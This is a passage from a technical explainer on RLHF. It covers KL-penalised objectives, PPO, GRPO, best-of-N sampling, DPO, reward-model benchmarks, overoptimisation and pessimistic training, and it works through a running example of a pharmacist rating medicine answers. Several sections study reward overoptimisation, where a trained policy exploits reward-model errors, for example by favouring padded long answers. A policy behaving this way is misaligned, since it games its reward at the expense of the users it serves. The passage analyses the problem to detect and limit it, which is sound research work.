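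The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. It is large if the policy often gives answers that the reference policy rarely gives. The number β sets how much reward the policy must gain to justify each unit of divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy's answers close to those on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

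The objective has an exact solution. Define

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The policy affects only the second term, which is largest when the divergence is zero. The best policy is therefore π\*, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. With a linear reward, β = 1 and a reference policy that gives every answer the same probability, π\* is the maximum-entropy model of an expert who writes answers.

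Suppose the reference policy gives three answers equally often. The first is short, the second is the same length but has one more accuracy point, and the third is as accurate as the first but 200 words longer. The table shows their probabilities after training on the hospital pharmacist's weights.

| Difference from the first answer (accuracy, length) | Learned reward | Before training | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
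|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| (1, 0) | 1.386 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| (0, 2) | 1.962 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

At β = 1, the average learned reward rises from 1.12 to 1.61, with a divergence of 0.21. The policy gives the answer that is longer but not more accurate 59% of the time, and gives the more accurate answer no more often than before. The longer answer's learned reward is 0.58 points higher than the accurate one's, with a standard error of 1.5, so the twenty comparisons barely support this difference. The objective does not account for this uncertainty, and a smaller β makes the policy rely more on the estimate.

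The reference policy can limit the damage. If it gave the long answer only 5% of the time and split the rest equally between the other two, the trained policy at β = 1 would give the accurate answer 70% of the time and the long one 13%. The same mechanism limits the probability of good answers that the reference policy rarely gives, and an answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero.

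Comparisons between answers to the same query can't determine any part of the reward that depends only on the query. This doesn't affect training, because that part cancels when we divide by Z. Doubling every weight has the same effect as halving β, so a heavier ridge penalty, which shrinks the weights, also keeps the trained policy closer to the reference model.

### Policy-gradient training

With three answers, π\* takes a few lines of arithmetic. With real text, Z is a sum over far too many answers, so the builder needs a method that only uses samples. Policy-gradient training repeats these steps:

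1. The current policy writes answers to a batch of queries.
2. The reward model scores each answer, and the program subtracts β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).
3. The program compares each penalised reward with a baseline, such as the average.
4. It raises the probabilities of the tokens in answers above the baseline and lowers those in answers below it.

At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so the penalty is zero and the three answers have penalised rewards of 0, 1.386 and 1.962. Their average, the baseline, is 1.116. The first update therefore makes the short answer less likely and the other two more likely, with the largest increase for the long one. As the long answer becomes more common, its penalty grows. At the solution for β = 1, all three penalised rewards equal the baseline, now 1.396, so training no longer changes the policy.

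Nikulkov says that builders most often use proximal policy optimisation (PPO) with learned reward models. PPO limits how far one update can change the probabilities. It also trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer, which gives a better baseline than a simple average. Nikulkov's modified reward model already makes such predictions, so it can also serve as the value model. In his experiments, this cut peak GPU memory by 27% and the time per step by 19%, and the resulting language model was equally good.

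A variant called GRPO needs no value model. The policy writes several answers to the same query, and the program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For the three answers, this gives −1.36, 0.33 and 1.03. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use GRPO at Alibaba to train language models that judge answers.

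Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the reward, so doubling θ no longer changes the result. But β then no longer has the same meaning for every query. If all the answers to a query score nearly the same, the division makes their small differences count as much as large differences between answers to other queries. When the weights are learned from only a few comparisons, many of those small differences are noise.

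### Picking the best of N answers

Instead of training the language model, the builder can have it write N answers to each query and return the one with the highest score. This works even if the builder can't change the model's weights, but each query requires generating N answers instead of one.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives two formulas for best-of-N sampling when no answers tie. The selected answer beats a fresh answer from the reference policy with probability N/(N + 1), and the divergence from the reference policy is log N − (N − 1)/N. The paper compares this win rate with the best that any policy could achieve at the same divergence. The gap is largest at N = 2, where it is less than one percentage point.

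The reward model determines the winners, so these win rates don't show whether the pharmacist would agree with them. The last two columns of the table show the method applied to the three answers above.

| N | Win rate, without ties | Divergence by the formula | Chance of the long answer | Actual divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 | 0.998 | 1.09 |

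Picking the better of two answers gives almost the same policy as training with β = 1. Picking the best of sixteen, the service would return the long answer almost every time. The actual divergence then levels off near log 3, or 1.10, while the formula keeps growing. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) explains that the formula is an upper bound, so the method can offer a better trade-off than the formula implies. The gap between the formula and the actual divergence matters most for queries that have few distinct answers.

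For the medicines service, picking the best of N answers is a sensible first use of a new reward model, because the builder can show the selected answers to a pharmacist before training the language model. The builder can later train the language model to imitate the selected answers, so the service no longer has to generate N answers each time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* covers this method, called rejection sampling, alongside reinforcement learning and methods that learn directly from comparisons.

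### Direct preference optimisation

The derivation of π\* wrote the reward in terms of the best policy for it:

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y given x)/π_ref(y given x)) + β log Z(x)

Rafailov and colleagues turn this into a training method. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference in reward between two answers to the same query, and log Z(x) is the same for both, so the sum that nobody can compute disappears. If the expert prefers y₁ to y₂, the loss is

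−log σ(β log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − β log(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)))

This is the usual loss for comparisons, with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward. Minimising it trains the language model directly on the pharmacist's choices, without using a separate reward model or generating answers during training. The method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

The three answers show why this works. After training at β = 1, their values of β log(π/π_ref) are −1.396, −0.009 and 0.566. Subtracting the first from the other two gives 1.386 and 1.962, which are the learned rewards. A policy trained by DPO therefore contains a reward, usually called its implicit reward, which anyone with both the trained and reference models can compute.

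Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is larger when the implicit reward ranks the rejected answer higher. Rafailov and colleagues found that language models could degenerate without this weighting. In their 2023 tests on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of texts better than PPO and matched or beat existing methods on summaries and single-turn conversations. Lambert now describes DPO as one of several interchangeable optimisers in pipelines with many rounds of feedback and training.

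### What a separate reward model adds

DPO doesn't learn a separate θ, so the pharmacist can't see that 200 extra words outweigh an accuracy point, and the builder can't lower the length weight or average it with a colleague's. DPO also learns only from answers an expert has compared, while a separate reward model can score new answers to queries no expert has seen.

The implicit reward is also less accurate. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds of reward from the same six language models, with the same comparisons and the same loss. The only difference was whether the score came from a linear layer on the last hidden state or, for the implicit reward, from β log(π/π_ref). The table shows how often each picked the preferred answer after training on UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat.

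| Test pairs | Linear layer | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from the same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Their explanation starts from how training on one comparison changes the score of another answer. If φ is fixed, a small training step changes the linear reward of a new answer in proportion to φ(new)·z, where z is the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's. A paraphrase of the preferred answer has a similar hidden state, so its score rises too. The implicit reward, by contrast, depends on the probabilities of particular words. If training makes "avoid ibuprofen" more likely, it can make "don't take ibuprofen" less likely, because "avoid" and "don't" are alternatives for the same position in the sentence.

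To test this, Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer agreement with a statement to disagreement, using four phrasings of each. Both kinds of reward ranked every pair correctly on the original phrasings. On paraphrases, the linear layer still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward did so for only about 2% of pairs, far worse than guessing. The mathematical argument assumes fixed hidden states, but its predictions held in these experiments, which trained the whole network.

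Some researchers had suggested a different cause, that an implicit reward must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle that requires finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to its start. Such a route is hard to find but easy to check. The implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, although its language model never produced a correct route.

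Nikulkov's results also favour the linear layer on complete answers. With the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, the linear layer picked the preferred answer 83.9% of the time, against 78.2% for a DPO-style implicit reward. The gap was wider with 32 billion parameters, at 93.5% against 82.6%. The implicit reward did better on incomplete answers, since it adds up a contribution from every token.

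The result is reversed for mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues do not establish why. When they trained models on mathematics and tested them on other subjects, both kinds of reward performed close to chance, so that experiment does not clearly repeat the result. The pharmacist's queries will mostly be new wordings of familiar questions, and the linear layer does better on these.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) compares RLHF and DPO in theory. A separate reward model can exploit sparse weights to learn from fewer comparisons, but the paper constructs a case in which DPO can't. RLHF does at least as well as DPO when the reward model can represent the expert's reward but the policy model can't represent the best policy. If only the reward model is too simple, which is a risk with three hand-made features, DPO can still find the best policy and RLHF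 may not.

### How many queries the policy needs

Comparisons determine how accurate the learned reward is. Policy training then uses a separate set of unlabeled queries, and the policy may do worse on new queries than on these. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, study this second source of error for linear rewards. They assume that the true reward of every answer is available during training, so their result does not account for error in the reward model.

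The policy in their analysis has the form π_ref(y) e^(θ·φ(x, y)), rescaled to add up to one, where θ is now the list of weights that policy training adjusts. With β = 1 and true weights θ\*, the gradient of the objective over n training queries is

V(θ)(θ\* − θ)

V(θ) is the covariance matrix of the answers' features under the current policy, averaged over the queries. Training stops when this product is zero. The weights are then correct in every direction in which answers to the same training query differ, but can be wrong in all other directions. For example, if answers to the same training query never differed in whether they mention kidney function, training would never correct the weight on that feature. The policy could then answer every training query perfectly and still answer badly when a patient asks about kidney disease.

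The main result needs three assumptions:

- Feature lists have a limited length.
- The true reward is linear in the features, and its weights also have a limited length.
- The training queries cover nearly all the directions in which features can point, and whatever they miss shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

Under these assumptions, the trained policy falls short of the best policy on the penalised objective for new queries by at most order 1/√n, ignoring logarithms, so halving the bound takes about four times as many queries. The rate does not depend on the number of features, which is encouraging for embeddings with thousands of numbers. But the constant in the bound grows when answers vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, as they often do in embeddings.

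The third assumption matters most, because it rules out a kidney question that resembles nothing in the training set. The builder can't verify it for queries that patients haven't asked yet, but can at least check how much of a new query's feature vector falls outside the directions that the training queries cover.

The analysis also covers partly optimised policies. After T steps of gradient ascent, the bound has an extra term of order T^(−1/4), or T^(−1/8) if each step uses one random query. Under the bound, reducing this term to order 1/√n takes about n² steps in the first case and n⁴ in the second. With 1,000 queries, that is about a million steps or a trillion, so the bound doesn't help in deciding how long to train. In simulations with 24 and 32 features, the shortfall shrank at about the predicted rate as queries were added.

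A real language model has billions of parameters, many more than the policy in this analysis, and it learns from an estimated reward. Training it on more queries would bring it closer to the solution for that estimate. With the hospital pharmacist's weights, that solution still gives the long answer 59% of the time. Zhu and colleagues' bound for comparisons applies to the error in θ, which only more information from the expert can reduce.

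### Reward models in use in 2025 and 2026

The linear layer on a transformer remains a standard source of reward when no program can check whether an answer is good. Nikulkov's April 2026 paper still treats the Bradley-Terry loss on the final token as the usual method, and more elaborate losses have not replaced it. Lambert gives the example of Meta's Llama 2, whose reward model was trained to score two answers further apart, by a set margin, when raters had a stronger preference. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as the models grew.

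In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the learned reward with an automatic check, such as comparing the final result with a known solution or running the code. The medicines service could automatically check whether an answer states a dose above the permitted maximum. Such a check doesn't inherit an expert's mistakes. But rule-based checks only work on tasks with verifiable answers, as Wang and colleagues point out, so the service couldn't use one to judge whether a warning is clear enough to a worried patient.

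Developers also train reward models to predict whether each step of a solution is correct. Labeling every step is expensive but informative. On ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning, a 72-billion-parameter model trained with step labels scored 78.3. Nikulkov's best model trained only on whether the final result was right scored 44.9, but it had eight billion parameters, so the labels account for only part of the gap.

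A more radical alternative is a generative reward model, a language model that writes a critique of two answers and then names the better one. It can draw on the language model's knowledge of medicines, and the pharmacist can read its critique. Wang and colleagues describe these models as more accurate and robust than models that output only a score, but Lambert says they tend to trail existing reward models on standard tests. Results vary with the test and the model, so the builder should compare both kinds on a few hundred of the pharmacists' choices.

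The written reasons can also be flawed even when the model chooses the right answer. Wang and colleagues compared critiques from several models with critiques that people had written for the same pairs. They estimated that Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer but gave a flawed critique in 26% of cases, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a seven-billion-parameter model trained as a judge. Newer models may do better. The estimates also depend on a language model, which matched the critiques and agreed with human labels on about 92% of a sample of 49.

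Flawed critiques are common because a model can often guess which of the two possible verdicts is right, whereas in mathematics wrong reasoning rarely leads to the right number. Rewarding only the verdict therefore also rewards lucky guesses. Wang and colleagues added a reward for critiques that made the same main points as a person's, and the models then chose the right answer more often. Since human critiques are expensive, they also trained a second reward model to predict this added reward for pairs without one. The second model outputs a single number, so this method still uses a scalar reward model to train the model that writes critiques.

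This gives the pharmacist a reason to write a line of explanation with some of her choices. The builder learns much more from "B misses the interaction" than from a click on A, and can use it to check a generative model's critiques or to identify a missing feature.

A generative model can also supply features to a linear reward. The builder writes a rubric of criteria, such as "names the risk to the kidneys" and "says what to take instead", and a language model marks each criterion as met or not. Adding up the points for the criteria met gives a linear reward, with the marks as φ and the points as θ. Experts often set the points by hand, but the builder could fit them to the pharmacist's comparisons by logistic regression. She could then read both the marks and the points, and correct either.

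## Finding and limiting errors in the learned reward

After training on the hospital pharmacist's reward at β = 1, the policy gives the long answer 59% of the time because of a length weight whose true value might be zero. The builder could have found this before training by testing the reward model. The builder can also train on a more cautious score, which is lower for answers that the comparisons give little information about.

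### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

The usual test is to fit the weights to some of the comparisons and count how often the reward model scores the preferred answer higher in the rest. All the pairs for one query should be in the same set, because otherwise a large model can do well by memorizing answers.

The expert's inconsistency limits how well a learned reward can predict his choices. Suppose the hospital pharmacist picks the more accurate answer 80% of the time when both answers are the same length, and 60% of the time when the more accurate one is a hundred words shorter. If half the pairs are of each kind, even his true weights would predict only 70% of his choices. On easier pairs, 70% would be a poor result, so the builder needs to know how consistent the pharmacist is on the same kinds of pair to judge the figure.

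Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. A model that gets 95 of 100 pairs right may be wrong about five wordy answers or five dangerous doses. The test pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs, so accuracy doesn't show how the model scores the unusual answers a trained policy writes.

### Rank correlation within a query

The pharmacist can also rank six or seven answers to one query, and the builder can compare her order with the model's. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the orders agree, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The builder should calculate it separately for each query and average the results, because any part of the reward that depends only on the query would distort a single calculation over the answers to all queries. Sun and colleagues used this test on their embedding-based rewards.

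Rank correlation depends on the order of all the answers, but a service that returns the highest-scoring answer uses only the one ranked first. If a reward model ranks 500 answers correctly except that it puts the worst one first, its rank correlation is 0.99, but the service returns the worst answer.

### The true quality of the best of N

A more direct test is to have the expert judge the answers that the reward model scores highest. For each of fifty queries, the policy generates 16 answers, and the pharmacist compares the highest-scoring one with a fresh answer from the same policy, without knowing which is which. If the model ranked answers exactly as she does and she made no mistakes, the highest-scoring answer would win 16 times in 17, or 94% of the time. The builder can repeat the test with 64 and 256 answers per query. If the highest-scoring answers start to win less often as the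 number of answers grows, they are scoring well because of the model's errors.

This test covers only answers that the reference policy occasionally produces. With 256 answers, the divergence from the reference policy is at most about 4.5. Policy training can move further, and answers that the reference policy almost never produces can become common.

### Coverage of the feature differences

The builder can run the coverage test without collecting new judgements. The builder subtracts the features of a standard answer from those of each answer the trained policy gives, then uses the covariance matrix of the weights to calculate the standard error of each difference in reward. For the hospital pharmacist, the standard error is 0.79 for one extra accuracy point, 2.04 for 200 extra words and 10.2 for a thousand extra words, which is so large that the score is a guess. The builder can track the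 average standard error during training and collect more comparisons if it rises.

A large standard error shows only that the score could be wrong. The test also can't detect errors caused by anything φ leaves out. If two answers differ only in whether they mention kidney function, and no feature records this, they have the same features, so the estimated difference in their scores is zero, with a standard error of zero.

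### Pairs that differ only in length or style

The builder can test for a length bias by padding an answer with 200 words that add nothing and measuring how much the score changes. If the features are hand-made, reading the weight on length is enough. The builder has to score real query-answer pairs when using an embedding, because length then has no weight of its own. Rewriting an answer with headings and bullet points similarly tests for a formatting bias.

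A rise in the score is a bias only if the expert doesn't share the preference. The hospital pharmacist may like fuller explanations, so the builder should ask him to judge some of the same pairs. A correlation between length and reward over ordinary answers is also weak evidence of bias, because careful answers are often longer. Duan and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on pairs in which the worse answer was longer.

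Changing one quality at a time can miss biases that appear only in combination. Oprea and Bâra found that length, toxicity, refusal and similarity to the query each had a weak effect alone, but their interactions influenced what the reward model learned. A model might favour length only in refusals, for example, so the builder could pad a few refusals and warnings as well as ordinary answers. Such tests still find only the biases that someone thought to look for.

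### Whether test scores predict training results

Public benchmarks apply the accuracy test to a fixed set of answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 queries, most of them written by real users and not previously published. For most queries, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. These queries cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on the subject. Queries in a sixth group, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, have many equally good answers. On these, a model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and gives the right answers similar scores.

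Malik and colleagues then tested whether the scores predicted how well a reward model picks answers. They had a language model write 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests, and had 113 reward models each pick the best one. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the picks was 0.87. This is good evidence that accuracy predicts best-of-N results, at least on tasks with answers that a program or another model can mark. *RM-Bench*, a benchmark that focuses on subtle errors and style, gave a similar result for code and mathematics in 2024.

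The results for policy training were much less encouraging. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same language model with PPO. That model averaged 54.1 before training, and a comparable model trained with DPO scored 60.3. The weakest reward models gave worse policies, but those with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 gave policies about as good as the DPO model. Within that range, a higher benchmark score brought almost no benefit.

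Some reward models with high benchmark scores hardly improved the policy. These had started from a different language model than the policy, or had learned from different kinds of query than PPO used. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had earlier found that, among the top models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the method behind a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself. For the medicines service, this means starting the reward model from the language model the service plans to train, and collecting comparisons on patients' real queries.

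They also found that a second pass through the comparisons sometimes helped, although the usual practice is to make only one. Eight of their 18 best reward models were trained with two passes.

### Overoptimisation

Training the policy raises the learned reward, and at first the true reward usually rises with it. Past some point, the policy finds answers that the reward model overrates, and the true reward begins to fall as a result, which is called overoptimisation.

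The hospital pharmacist's three answers are enough to produce it. Suppose his true weight on accuracy is 1.386, as estimated, but his true weight on length is 0.1, which is less than one standard error from the estimate of 0.981. The table shows what happens as β decreases and the policy can move further from the reference policy.

| β | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
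| Before training | 1.12 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 1.91 | 0.31 |

The learned reward keeps improving, so a builder who watches only that column would never know when to stop.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure this carefully. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with six billion parameters as the expert, and this "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They fitted smaller reward models, of three million to three billion parameters, to 90,000 of the pairs and optimised policies against these smaller models. They could then score every policy with the gold model.

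Let d be the square root of the divergence from the starting policy. The gold reward followed these two curves, measured from its starting level:

best of N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each experiment, and this β is unrelated to the penalty in the training objective. Under the best-of-N formula, the reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the reward declines more slowly and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per query, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

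Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold reward a policy could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Larger policies gained less from training than smaller ones, but they did not overoptimise more, and their gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

Selection alone explains part of the effect. Suppose the learned score equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. The expected true reward of an answer is then its score multiplied by Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(noise)). If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 has a true reward of 2 on average. High scores overstate the true reward, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of noise alone could therefore never make the true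 reward fall. The true reward can fall only if the errors grow as the policy moves away from the data. For example, an error in the length weight causes a larger error in the score as answers get longer.

Training without a separate reward model does not prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the overoptimisation formula for reinforcement learning to methods such as DPO, and found that it fits how often GPT-4 preferred the trained models' answers. Correcting for length changed the balance between divergence and quality but did not stop overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

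### How far a given number of comparisons can take the policy

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

Their theory treats the true rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m such draws is about σ√(2 log m) above the average. A divergence of K lets the policy choose the best of about e^K answers, which would give a gain of σ√(2K). But M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the others, so the gain can't exceed about the smaller of σ√(2K) and σ√(2 log 2M).

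The allowed divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons justifies at most about 0.7 more divergence. Doubling them also brings little extra reward, since going from 10,000 to 20,000 raises the theoretical limit by about 3%.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the expert, and the learned reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As M grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak reward closely followed √(log M), with an R² (the share of the variation explained) of about 0.95 to 0.99. A plain log M fitted the smallest model almost equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact square-root form. The √(log M) pattern also held when a third of the labels were reversed at random.

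These experiments picked or reweighted answers from a fixed pool without training a policy, and no people judged the answers. The theory also assumes that answers are independent, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside the pair. This leaves out the main advantage of a linear reward, in which a weight on warnings applies to every answer that contains one. A builder with three good features might therefore do better than the rule suggests. But the rule fitted language models that share features between answers, so extra comparisons alone are unlikely to make heavy optimisation safe.

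### Pessimism

Instead of stopping early, the builder can lower the score of answers that the comparisons cover poorly. Zhu and colleagues turn their error bound for comparisons into such a method. Let f be the right-hand side of that bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights then belong to the confidence set, which contains every list of weights θ′ with

√[(θ̂ − θ′)ᵀ(S + λI)(θ̂ − θ′)] ≤ f

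The set is an ellipsoid around the estimate θ̂. It is narrower in directions where the comparisons contain more large feature differences.

Pessimism means judging each policy by the least favourable weights in this set. Let μ(π) be the policy's average features, v a fixed reference vector, and u = μ(π) − v. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the lowest value of θ′·u over the ellipsoid is

θ̂·u − f √[uᵀ(S + λI)⁻¹u]

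This lower bound is the estimated reward minus a penalty. The square root is the coverage term, which is large when u points in a direction that the comparisons rarely tested. The pessimistic policy is the one with the highest lower bound.

Let u\* be the value of u for the best policy. If the true weights are in the confidence set, the pessimistic policy falls short of the best one by at most

2f √[u\*ᵀ(S + λI)⁻¹u\*]

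The proof has three steps. First, the pessimistic policy's true reward is at least its lower bound. Second, this lower bound is at least the best policy's, because the pessimistic policy is the one with the highest lower bound. Third, the best policy's lower bound is at most twice its penalty below its true reward, because the error in θ̂ can reduce its estimated reward by up to the penalty, and the lower bound then subtracts the penalty from that estimate.

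The guarantee therefore requires good coverage only of the best policy's answers. The comparisons can omit thousands of bad answers, because the penalty keeps the policy away from them. Maximising the estimated reward without this penalty requires good coverage of every answer, since any answer might have a score that is far too high. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for a given limit on the coverage term, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

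The reference vector v is included because comparisons measure only differences. Suppose every comparison is between two answers with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The data contain no information about the first weight, so with v = 0 both answers look extremely uncertain. But the answers share the first feature, so its weight can't affect the choice between them. Setting v = (1, 0) removes that feature, and the coverage term falls to at most 1. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature list in the data as v.

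### Four answers and one unlucky comparison

Zhu and colleagues give an example in which a greedy policy, which picks the answer with the highest estimated reward, keeps failing no matter how much data it has. We can read their four actions as replies to a patient who asks about taking ibuprofen with lisinopril. The first feature is 1 if the reply tells her to go ahead, and the second is 1 if it opens with a greeting. The third is always 0. The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

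| Reply | Features | True reward | Coverage term, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: go ahead, with a greeting | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 31.6 |
| 2: go ahead, no greeting | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 31.6 |
| 3: ask us first, no greeting | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4: ask us first, with a greeting | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between replies 1 and 2, so they test only the greeting. A single comparison, between replies 2 and 3, tests the dangerous advice. The expert prefers reply 2 in that comparison with probability σ(−1), or 27%.

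When this happens, the only evidence about the first weight points the wrong way, and the fit makes that weight positive unless the greeting wins so many of its comparisons that its weight takes up nearly all the length allowed for θ, which has a probability of at most about 2%. When the first weight is positive, the greedy policy tells the patient to go ahead, which is at least one point worse than reply 4. The expected shortfall is therefore at least 0.26. Zhu and colleagues state a lower bound of 0.1 for every n above one. Another million comparisons would make the weight on greetings very precise but would not change the probability of the dangerous error.

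The pessimistic policy accounts for how little the data contain about the first feature. The coverage term for replies 1 and 2 grows as √n, while f shrinks as 1/√n, so the penalty on these replies does not vanish. Whenever the confidence set contains the true weights, the lower bounds for replies 1 and 2 are at most −0.9 and −1, below the 0 for reply 3. For reply 4, the coverage term stays near 1 and the penalty shrinks to zero. With few comparisons, the policy may choose reply 3, which is 0.1 short of the best. As n grows, it eventually chooses reply 4. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's shortfall is at most a constant times log(1/δ)/√n.

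The example is extreme, because any sensible builder would ask about the dangerous advice more than once. But an embedding has thousands of directions, and a few thousand comparisons will test many of them only once or twice.

### Pessimism with twenty comparisons

The constant in f is unknown, so the builder has to choose the size of the penalty. A simple method is to subtract a chosen number of standard errors from each answer's score. The table shows the results for the hospital pharmacist, using the short answer that lacks the extra accuracy point as the reference.

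| Difference from the reference (accuracy, length) | Estimated reward | Standard error | One standard error lower | Two standard errors lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1.39 | 0.79 | 0.60 | −0.19 |
| (0, 2) | 1.96 | 2.04 | −0.08 | −2.12 |

Subtracting one standard error from the estimated rewards ranks the accurate answer above the long one. A policy trained on these lower scores with β = 1 gives the accurate answer 49% of the time, up from 33%, and the long one 25%, down from 59%. If the true length weight is 0.1, the average true reward rises from 0.58 to 0.72. Reducing β to 0.5 raises it further, to 0.92, whereas the same change lowered it from 0.58 to 0.48 when the policy trained on the estimated reward.

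Pessimistic training does worse than ordinary training if the original estimate was right. If the hospital pharmacist really values length at 0.981, pessimistic training at β = 1 gives an average true reward of 1.16, and ordinary training gives 1.61. Too large a penalty also stops the policy from learning anything. The accurate answer ranks first if the builder subtracts between 0.46 and 1.75 standard errors, but the reference answer ranks first if the builder subtracts two. A formal 95% confidence set for two weights corresponds to subtracting 2.45 standard errors. The builder can try several penalty sizes and have the pharmacist judge the best-of-N picks from each.

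The choice of reference also affects which answer pessimism selects. If the builder had used the long answer as the reference, its penalty and lower bound would both be zero. The accurate answer would have an estimated reward of −0.58 relative to it, with a standard error of 1.51 and a lower bound of −2.09, so pessimism would choose the long answer. When the data don't clearly favor either answer, the method chooses the reference, so the reference should be an answer the pharmacists have already approved.

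### Cheaper substitutes

Zhu and colleagues see the penalty for leaving the reference policy as a rough form of pessimism, since it keeps the policy near answers that the data cover. But this penalty depends only on how often the reference policy gives an answer. In the example, the reference policy gives all three answers equally often, so the penalty treats the accurate answer and the long one alike, even though the long answer's reward is far less certain. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved, but at any given divergence the gold reward was no higher than without it. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

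An ensemble of reward models estimates uncertainty from how much the models disagree. Sun and colleagues repeated earlier ensemble experiments using their embedding-based reward models, averaging the scores of ten models. The ensembles did significantly better than single models, and boosted decision trees gained more than small neural networks. The benefit shrank as the labels became more accurate and was smallest when about 5% of them were wrong. That makes sense if averaging mainly removes the effect of noisy labels.

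Averaging an ensemble's scores does not make the reward pessimistic, because the average of ten linear rewards is just another linear reward. To make it pessimistic, the builder has to subtract a penalty for disagreement among the models or take the lowest of the ten scores. A linear reward with a ridge penalty has only one best fit, so ten fits to the same comparisons would be identical. Each model therefore needs its own random resample of the comparisons, and the spread then approximates the standard errors that the Fisher information already gives. This makes ensembles more useful for neural networks, though even those models can share a mistake. Oprea and Bâra conclude from earlier studies that ensembles make rewards more robust but still leave weaknesses that a policy can exploit.

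Last-layer uncertainty applies the linear formula to a neural reward model. The builder treats the last hidden state as fixed features and calculates √[uᵀ(S + λI)⁻¹u] for each new answer. With 4,096 features, the builder must store and invert one table of about 17 million numbers. The reward model runs only once per answer, whereas an ensemble of ten large models would need ten runs. Zhang, Ton and colleagues combine this kind of estimate with adversarial policy optimisation in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024). The medicines system uses frozen embeddings, so the calculation is exactly the one in Zhu and colleagues' method and is the obvious choice. If training also changes the embedding, the calculation leaves out the uncertainty in the features. Zhu and colleagues' bound for nonlinear rewards contains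 an extra term that does not shrink as the builder collects more comparisons.

### When the features leave something out

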